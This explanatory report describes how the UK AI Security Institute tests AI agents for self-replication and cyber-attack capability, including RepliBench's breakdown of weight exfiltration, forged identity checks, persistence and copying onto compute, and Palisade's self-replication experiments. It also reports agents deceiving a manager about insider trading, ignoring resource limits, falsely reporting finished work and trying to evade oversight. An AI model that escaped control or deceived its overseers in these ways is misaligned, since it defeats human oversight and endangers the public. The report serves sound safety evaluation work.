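# How the UK AI Security Institute measures self-replication, autonomy and cyber-attack capability in AI models

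## The two threats and the basics of testing AI agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most advanced AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, including the ability to attack computer systems and the ability to copy themselves onto new machines and keep running where nobody can switch them off. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025.

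Testing began in the month of the launch. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported that it had evaluated 16 models after a year. The count had passed 30 by December 2025, when AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out. The institute has no say over whether a company releases a model. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute is not a regulator and does not designate any system as safe. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and it publishes only some of its findings.

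### Access to models, and why safeguards come off

AISI depends on developers' goodwill to test their models. At the 2023 summit the leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all done so. AISI usually accesses a model through an API, which lets it send text to the company's servers and receive the model's replies. Some companies give AISI this access before the public release, and in some cases the model it tests has different safeguards from the public version.

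In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed what an outside tester needs. A "helpful only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to be harmless, was high on the list, as was the ability to turn off other safeguards. The list also included fine-tuning access, meaning the ability to train the model further. AISI still often lacked this access at the end of 2025.

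Testing a model with its safeguards off can show skills that refusals would hide. If a model refuses to break into a practice server, it scores zero, but that score doesn't measure its skill. The hidden skill matters because refusals have so far failed when people try to get around them. By December 2025 AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's refusals across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. The answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

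Safeguards slow attackers down. In two of AISI's tests on biological misuse, six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's defences and more than seven hours to get past the second's. A score measured without safeguards therefore overstates what a casual user could get out of the public product. It is a better guide to what a determined attacker could get, or someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify).

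### Loss of control and cyber misuse

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The version AISI has studied most closely is autonomous replication, in which an AI agent creates working copies of itself on other computers without human help. The agent would need a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a computer powerful enough to run them. It would probably need money or an account to pay for the computer, and then a way to stay on it. It would have to complete these steps in sequence without anyone noticing, after starting the process either on its own initiative or because someone told it to.

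It would be irresponsible to release a model onto the internet to see what happens, so AISI's researchers break the overall ability into component abilities and test those. They build mock websites, services and networks, and record whether an agent can carry out each component when told to. This work led to RepliBench, AISI's set of 20 task families. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes an early task that tested whether a model could copy out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without being detected by a second model monitoring it.

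In offensive cyber misuse, a person uses the model as a tool. The person supplies the intention, picks the target, and perhaps provides a first foothold in the victim's network. They need a model that complies, or a jailbreak that makes it comply. They also need whatever skill the model lacks, and this is the quantity worth measuring. A criminal might use the model as an adviser and carry out the attack personally. The natural test for this case compares people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. If the criminal instead hands over the whole job, the natural test gives an agent a practice target and records how far it gets alone. AISI also uses a method in between, "expert probing", in which specialists work with a model to find the least human help it needs to finish a task. Most of AISI's published cyber scores come from agents working alone.

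The two threats share some skills. An agent able to break into a developer's servers could steal the model's weights, which would be as useful to a runaway model as to a thief. AISI's agenda includes tests of this ability. Its definition of "autonomous systems" risk also spans the two threats, covering both systems that take harmful action without meaningful oversight and misuse that escalates out of control. Deliberately releasing a self-copying agent would fall under both.

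### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when asked, and propensity is what it would do unprompted. Two demonstrations at the 2023 summit, which AISI later wrote up, illustrate the difference.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, instructed an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. The agent planned a phishing attack, a scam that tricks someone into giving away private information. In one run it researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to complete the set-up for sending it. Because METR had told the agent to attack, this tested its capability rather than its inclination to attack someone unprompted.

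Apollo Research, another evaluation group, put an agent in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and made it aware that insider trading is illegal. One simulated colleague then warned that the company was close to bankruptcy, and another passed on an insider tip. The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time, though nobody had ordered it to, and frequently lied about what it had known when its manager asked. This result is evidence about propensity, but AISI cautioned that a single staged example does not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

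Nearly all the scores AISI publishes on replication and hacking are capability scores, which measure what a model can do. For instance, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that when staff tested Anthropic's model in April 2026, they explicitly directed it to attack and gave it the network access to do so. This set-up is right for assessing misuse, since a human attacker would do the same. Loss of control also depends on whether a model is inclined to do such things, which capability scores don't measure. A very low score can support an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do what the harm requires. If a model cannot copy itself, for example, it hardly matters whether it is inclined to. A high score rules out that argument but doesn't show whether the model would act on its capability.

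Propensity is also harder to measure, because the worrying behaviour may be rare. If a model attempted something drastic once in 10,000 runs, a tester who ran it 1,000 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing (0.9999^1000 = 0.905). In December 2025, AISI said there was not yet evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. For the same reason, that statement is informative about common behaviour but much less so about rare behaviour. A capability test can also produce evidence about propensity by accident. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

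### How a test of an agent runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, instructions and memory so it can take many actions in a row without a human directing each step. In a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, the institute and its American counterpart described the loop that most such agents follow (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

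In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the agent solves a self-contained security puzzle by finding a hidden string of characters, called the flag. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything the agent has done so far. It converts the model's reply into a command, such as a shell command, and runs it. The scaffold then adds the output to the record and sends the model the longer prompt. This continues until the agent submits the flag or uses up its allowance. AISI's instructions are often very short. One sample prompt gives the web address where the flag is hidden and asks the agent to find it.

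The allowance is usually a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) In the agent tests it published in May 2024, AISI capped short tasks at 300,000 tokens and long ones at 10 million. By April 2026 it was giving agents 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. Larger budgets tend to raise scores, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

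The scaffold also affects the score. The early version of o1 that the two institutes tested had trouble formatting its commands, so even a good idea could fail. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. This kind of work, which aims to get the best performance a model is capable of, is called elicitation. Tuning a scaffold on the same tasks used for scoring would inflate the scores, so AISI tunes on one set of tasks and tests on another. A success shows that the model can do the task in that setting, but a failure is weaker evidence because the testers may not have found the right set-up.

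All of the agent's commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, because the agent writes arbitrary code, is sometimes told to break into systems, and may try things testers can't predict. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation: restricting which tools the agent has, protecting the machine that hosts the sandbox, and limiting what the agent can reach over the network. For cyber tasks, the sandbox also contains the practice targets.

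Inspect is the software framework that connects these parts. AISI built it for its own tests and released it as open-source software in April 2024, and other governments and some leading developers have since adopted it. According to the documentation for AISI's *Inspect*, a test has three main components: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that produces the answers, and a "scorer" that marks them. In a capture-the-flag test, the dataset holds the puzzles, the solver is the agent in its scaffold, and the scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains the flag. The framework runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands in, so the model is never supposed to touch the software that grades it.

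### Scoring repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times, and they have two common ways of scoring the results.

The mean success rate is the simpler of the two. For each task, the tester divides successes by attempts, so that 3 successes in 10 gives 0.3, and then averages these rates over all the tasks. In its trends report, AISI used 10 attempts per task unless it stated otherwise. To measure uncertainty, it calculated the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Extra attempts at the same tasks therefore reduce the uncertainty only up to a point. In the o1 exercise, the American institute ran 40 public capture-the-flag puzzles 10 times each, and o1's mean success rate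 was 34.5% with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. The margin was wide despite the 400 attempts because there were only 40 different puzzles.

The other measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent solves a task 7% of the time, the probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.93^10, or about 48%. Its pass@10 is therefore about 52%, compared with a success rate of 7% on a single attempt.

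In practice nobody knows p, and using an estimate from a few runs in the formula gives a biased answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), an early source for the measure, uses a method that avoids this bias. Evaluators run the task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. That share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in 10 runs, pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 30%, whereas putting p = 0.1 into the simple formula gives 27%.

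The same formula can't reliably convert a suite's average score into a pass@k, because extra attempts don't help with tasks the model can't solve. If o1 had had a 34.5% chance on every one of those 40 puzzles, its pass@10 would have been above 98%. Its actual pass@10 was 45%, because it solved 18 of the puzzles at least once, many of them on every attempt, and never solved the other 22.

Which measure is more useful depends on the threat. Pass@k suits an attacker who can tell at once whether an attempt worked and loses nothing by trying again, such as someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer. It is much less suitable for an attack on a defended network, because a failed attempt may raise the alarm, and then the next attempt is no longer independent of the last. The same is true of a model trying to escape its developer's control. In those cases reliability on a single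 try matters more, and models with the same pass@k can differ widely in it. For example, on a group of tasks set at the level of a security professional with one to three years' experience, o1 and an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a pass@10 of 60%, but their single-attempt success rates were 60% and 13%. The group had only three tasks, which is too few to compare the two models reliably.

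### From chat to simulated networks

AISI's earliest cyber work relied on conversation and expert judgement. Before the 2023 summit, it worked with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose specialists divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The method's weakness was its reliance on the specialists' opinions, without a comparison group of novices working without a model.

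Capture-the-flag tasks can be scored without human judgement because the agent either finds the string or does not. AISI used them for the cyber scores in its first technical blog post on its evaluations, published in May 2024. It tested five publicly available models, which it anonymised using the names of colours. The cyber tests used 83 public puzzles aimed at high-school students and 12 aimed at university students. AISI's experts also wrote 10 private puzzles, because the public ones and their solutions might have been in the models' training data.

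The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles. On the university set, they sometimes reverse-engineered a file but solved no other kind of problem. They did about as well on the private puzzles as on the public ones, which suggests that they were not just reciting remembered solutions. These scores overstate how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, because AISI gave each model three attempts at a puzzle and counted one success as a solve (in effect, pass@3). A puzzle that a model solves on one try in five therefore has nearly an even chance of counting as solved (1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488).

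In the same post, AISI also reported results on autonomy. The tasks were ordinary digital work, mostly software engineering, sorted by how long an expert would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take under an hour. Long ones, such as building a web application, could take more than four hours and as many as 20. The two best models completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, this time averaged over 10 runs, and none of the long ones. They failed short tasks because of small coding errors. On the long ones, they began with sensible plans but then did not test their work properly or failed to correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported finishing steps that they had not finished. Agents with these weaknesses were unlikely to pose either threat.

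AISI then moved its autonomy tests from general software work to the specific components of self-replication, and published RepliBench in April 2025. For cyber-attacks, it added harder puzzles and then cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must chain many steps together to complete an attack. A puzzle tests one skill in isolation, but a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines, and an agent that is good at each step may still fail to complete the whole sequence.

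## How RepliBench breaks self-replication into tasks

RepliBench separately tests each skill that self-replication requires. The AI Security Institute's blog post *RepliBench*, which introduced the benchmark in April 2025, describes autonomous replication as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can go on to replicate across the internet. More exactly, an agent replicates autonomously when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help, and the process can continue only if the copy can do the same.

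### What counts as autonomous replication

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that must reach the new machine for a copy to work: the model's weights, the application code that turns the model into an agent, and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software that both need to run. A file of weights does nothing until a program loads it, and without the application code the loaded model can only produce text.

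*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark, uses a stricter definition of self-replication, which also requires the replication to persist and to work in different computing environments. AISI treats persistence as one of the component skills of replication, so the two definitions are close in practice.

AISI's own wording has varied more. In its trends report, AISI describes self-replication as models making new copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. No RepliBench run could meet that description, because the benchmark tests capability and the agent in each run follows AISI's instructions.

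When it introduced RepliBench, AISI explained its focus on ability by pointing to experiments in which models had tried to disable oversight or move their own weights out of their developer's control. It suggested that a lack of capability, rather than a lack of motive, may prevent models from doing this outside experiments. That inference relies heavily on staged experiments, but if it is right, a rise in capability would remove the main barrier, and a test of capability would give the earliest warning.

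A computer worm also copies itself from machine to machine without human help. According to the engineering association IEEE, a worm is a complete program that runs on its own and spreads by exploiting weaknesses in software or login systems. A single worm can infect thousands of machines within minutes. Its programmer writes the copying routine in advance, and the worm copies all of its code to each new machine.

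Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model normally has no way to look at its own weights. An ordinary program can duplicate itself by copying its file, but a model on its own can't. An agent could copy its weights if its tools gave it access to the disk that stores them. Often they don't, because the model runs on the developer's servers while the scaffold runs somewhere else and exchanges text with it.

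Models are also big. One that Zhang and colleagues tested has 72 billion parameters, which take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it needs expensive processors to run at a useful speed. Hintze argues that these requirements would make the covert spread of a current model easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms might change that. But an agent is more flexible than a worm. A worm that relies on a single flaw stops spreading once everyone has fixed the flaw, whereas an agent could look for another way in or rent a computer.

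When a person copies a model, the model has not replicated autonomously. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights. This may put a dangerous system beyond its developer's control, but it doesn't show what the system can do, because the person did the work. Cases where a person does only part of the work are harder to classify. For example, if someone passes an identity check for an agent that does everything else, the agent has replicated with help.

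Agents also start other agents during ordinary work. Usually the first agent opens a new session with the same model on the same servers and gives it part of the job. The model's weights stay on those servers, and the developer can still switch off both agents.

In a less clear-cut case, Zhang and colleagues put an agent in charge of a service on a cluster of machines and asked it to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. They didn't tell the agent to copy itself, but it could add copies of its own service, which was a sensible way to cope with a surge. The researchers counted how often each model made more copies than the job needed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in all 10 trials. Qwen made more than necessary every time, for a total of 66 copies, while Claude never did and made 20.

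In a variant of the experiment, the instructions forbade the agent to use up the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, but Claude Sonnet 4 disobeyed and still made them in every trial. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high replication success rate is a poor guide to risk, and they class RepliBench among the benchmarks that measure only capability. They are right about RepliBench, but their own experiment provides little evidence about capability, because the agent only had to request copies from the cluster's management software, which is far easier than setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine.

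In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists, proposed a "red line" on AI systems copying or improving themselves. Under its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no system should be able to do either without both explicit human approval and human help. An ordinary subagent has both, but the agent in RepliBench has only approval, because AISI tells it what to do and gives it no help.

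The red line also covers an AI system that builds a new system as capable as itself, which takes much more computation than copying a file. When Hintze had a model with only 0.6 billion parameters teach a "child" model from its own output, the process took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Copying existing weights, which RepliBench tests, is the more realistic near-term route to replication.

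### The 2023 work on replication and adaptation

A forerunner to RepliBench came in 2023, when the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested agents for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). The team later became METR, the group behind the phishing demonstration at the Bletchley summit. That demonstration was one of the ARA tasks.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues singled out this group of abilities in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* because once a system can make many copies of itself outside human control, it becomes much harder to put a limit on what it might do. The copies could spend money on making more copies or training better successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage if enough copies committed them.

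Their definition overlaps with RepliBench's four capabilities but isn't the same:

| Ability | ARA, as Kinniment and colleagues define it | RepliBench's four capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights out of a controlled environment | Not required | Included |
| Making money and obtaining computing power | Included | Included |
| Installing the weights and scaffold on new systems | Included | Included |
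| Keeping access and avoiding human control | Not listed | Included |
| Improving itself | Included | Not listed |
| Noticing that a strategy has failed and switching to another | Included | Not listed separately |

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out the theft of weights because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody leaked or stole a model. In that case, the agent might have its weights from the start. AISI included the theft of weights in RepliBench, which suits models whose developers keep the weights secret. RepliBench does not cover self-improvement, but AISI separately tests whether agents can do AI research.

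The 2023 team built four agents, three from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The harder ones included installing an open-weight model on a rented server and writing a new agent from scratch. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps.

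The Claude agent failed when the team asked it to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong location, then tested the script by shutting the scaffold down. The agent kept running only because the program it shut down was a stand-in for the real scaffold.

The researchers chose tasks that were easier than full autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They were fairly confident that an agent capable of ARA could do most or all of the tasks, so they took the failures as good evidence that the agents they tested were far from that capability. They did not think the results gave much assurance about the next generation of models. RepliBench, AISI's later benchmark, uses the same reasoning, but it is broader and derives its tasks more systematically.

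### Working backwards from the outcome

AISI derived its tasks using a modified form of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to find out how a system could fail. As *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes it, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as the failure of a spacecraft's main engine, and works backwards to find what could cause it. The analyst then does the same for each cause until the tree reaches basic events, such as the failure of a single component or a human error.

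Logical "gates" connect the levels of the tree. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Suppose that system D fails only if part A fails and at least one of parts B and C fails as well. In the notation of fault trees, where a dot stands for AND and a plus sign for OR, this is

D = A · (B + C).

In RepliBench's tree the unwanted event at the top is a success, namely an agent that has replicated. AISI found that this would take four capabilities. If W stands for obtaining the weights, C for replicating onto a computer, M for obtaining money or other resources, and P for persistence, the top of the tree reads

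R = W · C · M · P.

AISI then divided each capability into smaller parts until they were narrow enough to test. For instance, an agent that needs computing power might rent it from a cloud provider. To do that, it needs an account, and to open one it has to fill in a form and pass the verification steps. The breakdown ends in 20 evaluations, or task families, each containing several tasks.

AISI's post gives the total number of tasks as 65 in the main text and 86 in a figure caption, and doesn't explain the difference. Both passages give the number of families as 20, and AISI counts families rather than tasks in its headline results.

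The four capabilities are joined by an AND at the top of the tree, so an agent that lacks any one of them cannot replicate by the routes in the tree. A failure can therefore support an inability argument. Success on every part is weaker evidence that the agent can replicate. An agent that completed each of four independent stages on 80% of attempts would complete all four in a row only 41% of the time (0.8^4 = 0.41). Real stages also aren't independent, since a careless move while opening an account might get the agent discovered a week later.

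A fault tree also covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, as Stamatelatos and colleagues stress. The same caution applies to RepliBench, and AISI limits its claim to the model of replication that it used. An agent doesn't need to steal weights that are already public, or make money if a human sympathiser pays its bills, so low scores on those tasks would not be reassuring in such cases.

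### The four capabilities and their tasks

AISI's blog post gives five of the 20 task families as examples, with one or two for each capability.

**Obtaining the weights.** The Weight Exfiltration task family tests whether an agent can extract its own weights from a controlled environment. The agent has to move a set of model weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength, and in some versions the weights are encrypted. This capability matters most for closed models, because an agent would first have to get past the developer's security to create an independent copy.

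**Replicating onto compute.** "Compute" means computing power and the machines that supply it. Once the agent has the weights and a machine, it must get a copy running. In Recursive Replication, it has to deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, which means serving a set of weights and running an agent script. AISI then checks whether the copy can carry out the same task. This makes the test much more demanding, because a small fault in the set-up may leave the first copy running but prevent it from making another.

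**Obtaining resources.** An agent needs either computing power or the money to buy it. Two of the five examples test whether it can get these. In AWS Signup, the agent opens an account with Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider, and has to complete simulated email and text-message verification. In Pass KYC Check, it faces a simple version of the "know your customer" checks that financial firms use to confirm a customer's identity. It must produce a photograph of an invented identity document and a matching selfie. AISI considers this skill crucial for gaining access to the ordinary financial system. Other tasks include creating a Bitcoin wallet and sending a payment from it.

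**Persistence** requires the agent to keep its access to the new machines and avoid coming back under human control for an extended period. The post's example is Command & Control, a task named after the systems attackers use to send orders to many machines at once. The agent must build such a system across a network to a fixed specification, which allows objective scoring. The task mainly tests engineering, and it gives only indirect evidence about whether an agent could evade people searching for it for months, which no short test can observe.

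### Simulated services and harder variants

AISI runs all these tasks in a sandbox and, where possible, simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers, mainly for safety. An agent that succeeded with real services would open accounts under false pretences and spend real money, and it might leave an unauthorised copy of itself running.

Simulation also removes the need for constant human supervision. In the 2023 tests, human overseers reviewed many of the actions that would have affected the outside world. They intercepted phishing emails, played the victim, and rewrote the model's refusals so the run could continue. In one phishing run, they had to rewrite refusals ten times. This was feasible for 48 runs, but RepliBench's figures cover seven models, which would mean 4,550 runs if each model attempted 65 tasks 10 times.

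A simulated website also stays the same from one round of testing to the next. If Amazon redesigned its real sign-up page between rounds, nobody could tell whether a change in the scores came from the models or from the page.

Simulating services makes the tests less realistic. In 2023, one agent gave up on a web-hosting company's sign-up process when it met a security check, and another ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. A simulated service contains only the obstacles its designers put in. AISI acknowledges that its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions and that an agent might pass them but still fail in a real setting. Its goals for future work include end-to-end tests under realistic security, which it considers difficult to build because real systems are so complex.

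Harder variants make up for some of the lost realism. In Weight Exfiltration, for example, AISI varies how well the weights are protected. Nearly every capable agent might succeed if the weights were unprotected, so AISI could not distinguish between them, and using only the strongest protection might make every agent fail, hiding any progress until one succeeded. A range of difficulty lets AISI see improvement earlier, and the hardest variants are the best guide to what an agent could do against real defences.

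### The April 2025 results

The AI Security Institute published the first results on 22 April 2025. None of the seven leading models it tested could perform every component of autonomous replication. The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 of the 20 when tested on the hardest variants.

AISI wrote that the latest models could "reliably succeed" at many of the subtasks, but these headline figures don't establish reliability. A model that succeeds on about 7% of single attempts can reach a pass@10 of 50%. At that rate, an agent with only one chance to get its weights past a developer's security team would have poor odds.

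Models did best on tasks with a clearly defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose a suitably sized machine and handle cryptocurrency payments. These tasks are close to the routine office and programming work that developers train models to do, so it is unsurprising that models learned these skills first.

Models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed the identity check completely. Many of their forged identity cards were simple drawings that would not fool anyone. AISI concluded that an agent would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help.

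How much protection this offers depends on whether an agent can pay for a computer without an identity check. If every way of paying required one, failing it would block replication entirely. If some sellers accepted cryptocurrency without checking identity, the route with the check would be one branch under an OR gate in the tree, and the agent could take another. The models' skill with cryptocurrency makes that second possibility worth taking seriously.

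Models also had trouble setting up a robust copy of an agent from scratch and keeping it running, and they could not get past the more realistic defences around model weights. In AISI's tests from the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were still better at obtaining money and compute than at replicating onto the compute or keeping access to it.

Unlike filling in a form, these later-stage tasks require the agent to make several machines work together, and an early mistake may not show until something stops running. Models also sometimes avoided a task or stopped before finishing it, so their scores did not depend only on skill.

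AISI did not expect all of these barriers to last. Performance on the benchmark was already rising from one model to the next. Image generators had also improved since the tests, and AISI predicted that later models would score substantially higher on the identity check.

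## What replication and autonomy scores show

The April 2025 results compared seven models at a single point in time. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI ordered RepliBench scores by model release date to show how fast the component skills had improved. The best model from early 2023 averaged a success rate of less than 5% across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, averaged more than 60%.

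### The replication series from 2023 to 2025

The December figures are mean success rates over ten attempts per task, a stricter measure than the pass@10 figures from April. To average 60%, a model has to succeed on most of its attempts.

The series covers only 11 of the 20 evaluations. These include some for each of the four capabilities, but AISI doesn't explain why it used those 11. A model that averaged 60% on them could average anywhere from 33% on all 20, if it failed the other nine every time, to 78%, if it always passed them.

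With so few evaluations, the margin of error is also wide. If a model's success rates on 11 tasks have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error is 35/√11, or about 11 points. That is too large to rank a model at 65% above one at 60%, but the rise from under 5% to over 60% is far larger than this error. Actual progress may have been faster than the scores suggest, because AISI dates each model by its first release but tested later versions of some pre-2025 models.

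For the third quarter of 2025, AISI also gives the top score among five leading models on each of the four capabilities: 84% for obtaining compute, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for persistence and 46% for replicating onto compute. These scores may belong to different models. They only loosely fit AISI's summary that models struggled at the later stages, because the top score for persistence is just 10 points below the one for obtaining weights. Replicating onto compute, which means setting up a working copy on a new machine, has by far the lowest score.

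The 80% average for obtaining weights does not show that models can get past strong protection, because they could reach it by copying poorly protected weights every time while still failing against the strongest defences. In April, models could not get past the more realistic defences. In December, AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions.

### Wider tests of autonomy

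RepliBench is one of three groups of tests that AISI uses to track autonomy. Another covers "precursor" skills, which an agent would need before it could do anything hazardous on its own. The third covers simplified AI research and development, because AI systems that could do this work might dramatically speed up AI development.

The most precise public figures come from software engineering. AISI sorted clearly specified software tasks by how long experts thought a human expert would need, from under 15 minutes to more than an hour. In late 2023, the best models completed less than 5% of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour. By mid-2025, they completed 42%.

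These tasks are relevant to replication because installing a model on an unfamiliar server is also a long software job. In May 2024, AISI's agents failed at long tasks partly because they did not check their work or correct early mistakes. The 42% result suggests that models had partly overcome this weakness by 2025. The two results aren't directly comparable, however, because the long tasks of 2024 could take an expert more than four hours, while the longest group of tasks here starts at one hour.

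### Evidence from 2026

The public series ends in 2025. AISI published dozens of blog posts between the trends report and late October 2026, but none of their titles mentions new RepliBench scores. The closest is a March 2026 post on SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. The 2025 scores therefore do not describe today's models, which are several releases newer.

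Replication also has a smaller formal role in developers' safety policies than it once did. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved it to a category that does not hold up a release. Developers still discuss the risk. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on a model removing its own weights from the developer's control ("self-exfiltration") and then operating autonomously.

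Scores on other kinds of autonomy have lost much of their value for a different reason. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored too close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether the model could automate AI research.

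The most informative newer replication test comes from Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole replication sequence in one run, which RepliBench does not do. The researchers started the agent on one machine and instructed it, in a single prompt, to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. The second machine ran a web application with one planted weakness. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

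The open-weight models in the test copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. The Claude and GPT results show that these models could install a model, but not that they could get their own weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI.

The table gives the number of runs that reached each stage, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

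| Model | Runs | Took control of the machine | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs.

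In a further trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. Each copy broke into the next machine. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the first prompt. But chains usually failed. With the larger Qwen3.5 model, 19% of attempts at a first copy succeeded. In later tests that started from a successful copy, the rate fell to 9% for the second step and 6% for the third.

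The targets were easy. The prompt gave the agent the target's address, and the target had no defences beyond the flawed application. It also had processors powerful enough to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, but they did not test that step.

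Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, expects that even moderate monitoring would make the results look far less scary. O'Reilly argues that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for each new copy would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues answer that such transfers are routine where people run AI models. Their answer is fair for the machines best suited to host a copy, but much weaker for an ordinary office network.

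### The inability argument, premise by premise

AISI designed RepliBench partly to provide evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case based on inability to replicate would run like this:

1. To replicate, an agent must be able to do every component of replication.
2. The tests cover those components.
3. A model that fails a component in the test would also fail at it in the real world.
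4. So a model that fails the tests cannot replicate.

The AI Security Institute concludes more cautiously that models unable to do all the tasks "likely can't autonomously replicate", and it limits this conclusion to its own assumptions about how replication would happen.

A model needs every component only if it follows one of the routes in AISI's fault tree. In April 2025, every model failed the identity check, which was some of the best evidence that they could not replicate. Palisade's agents never faced an identity check, because they took over a computer that somebody else was already paying for and so needed neither money nor an account. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this.

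An agent could even leave the weights on the developer's servers, copy only its scaffold to a new machine, and keep sending requests to those servers. The developer could stop this copy by closing the account, so it would be far less independent than a copy with its own weights.

A model also has fewer components of replication to complete if a human helper opens the account and pays for the server. If a model fails an identity check, that is therefore evidence only that it cannot replicate without help.

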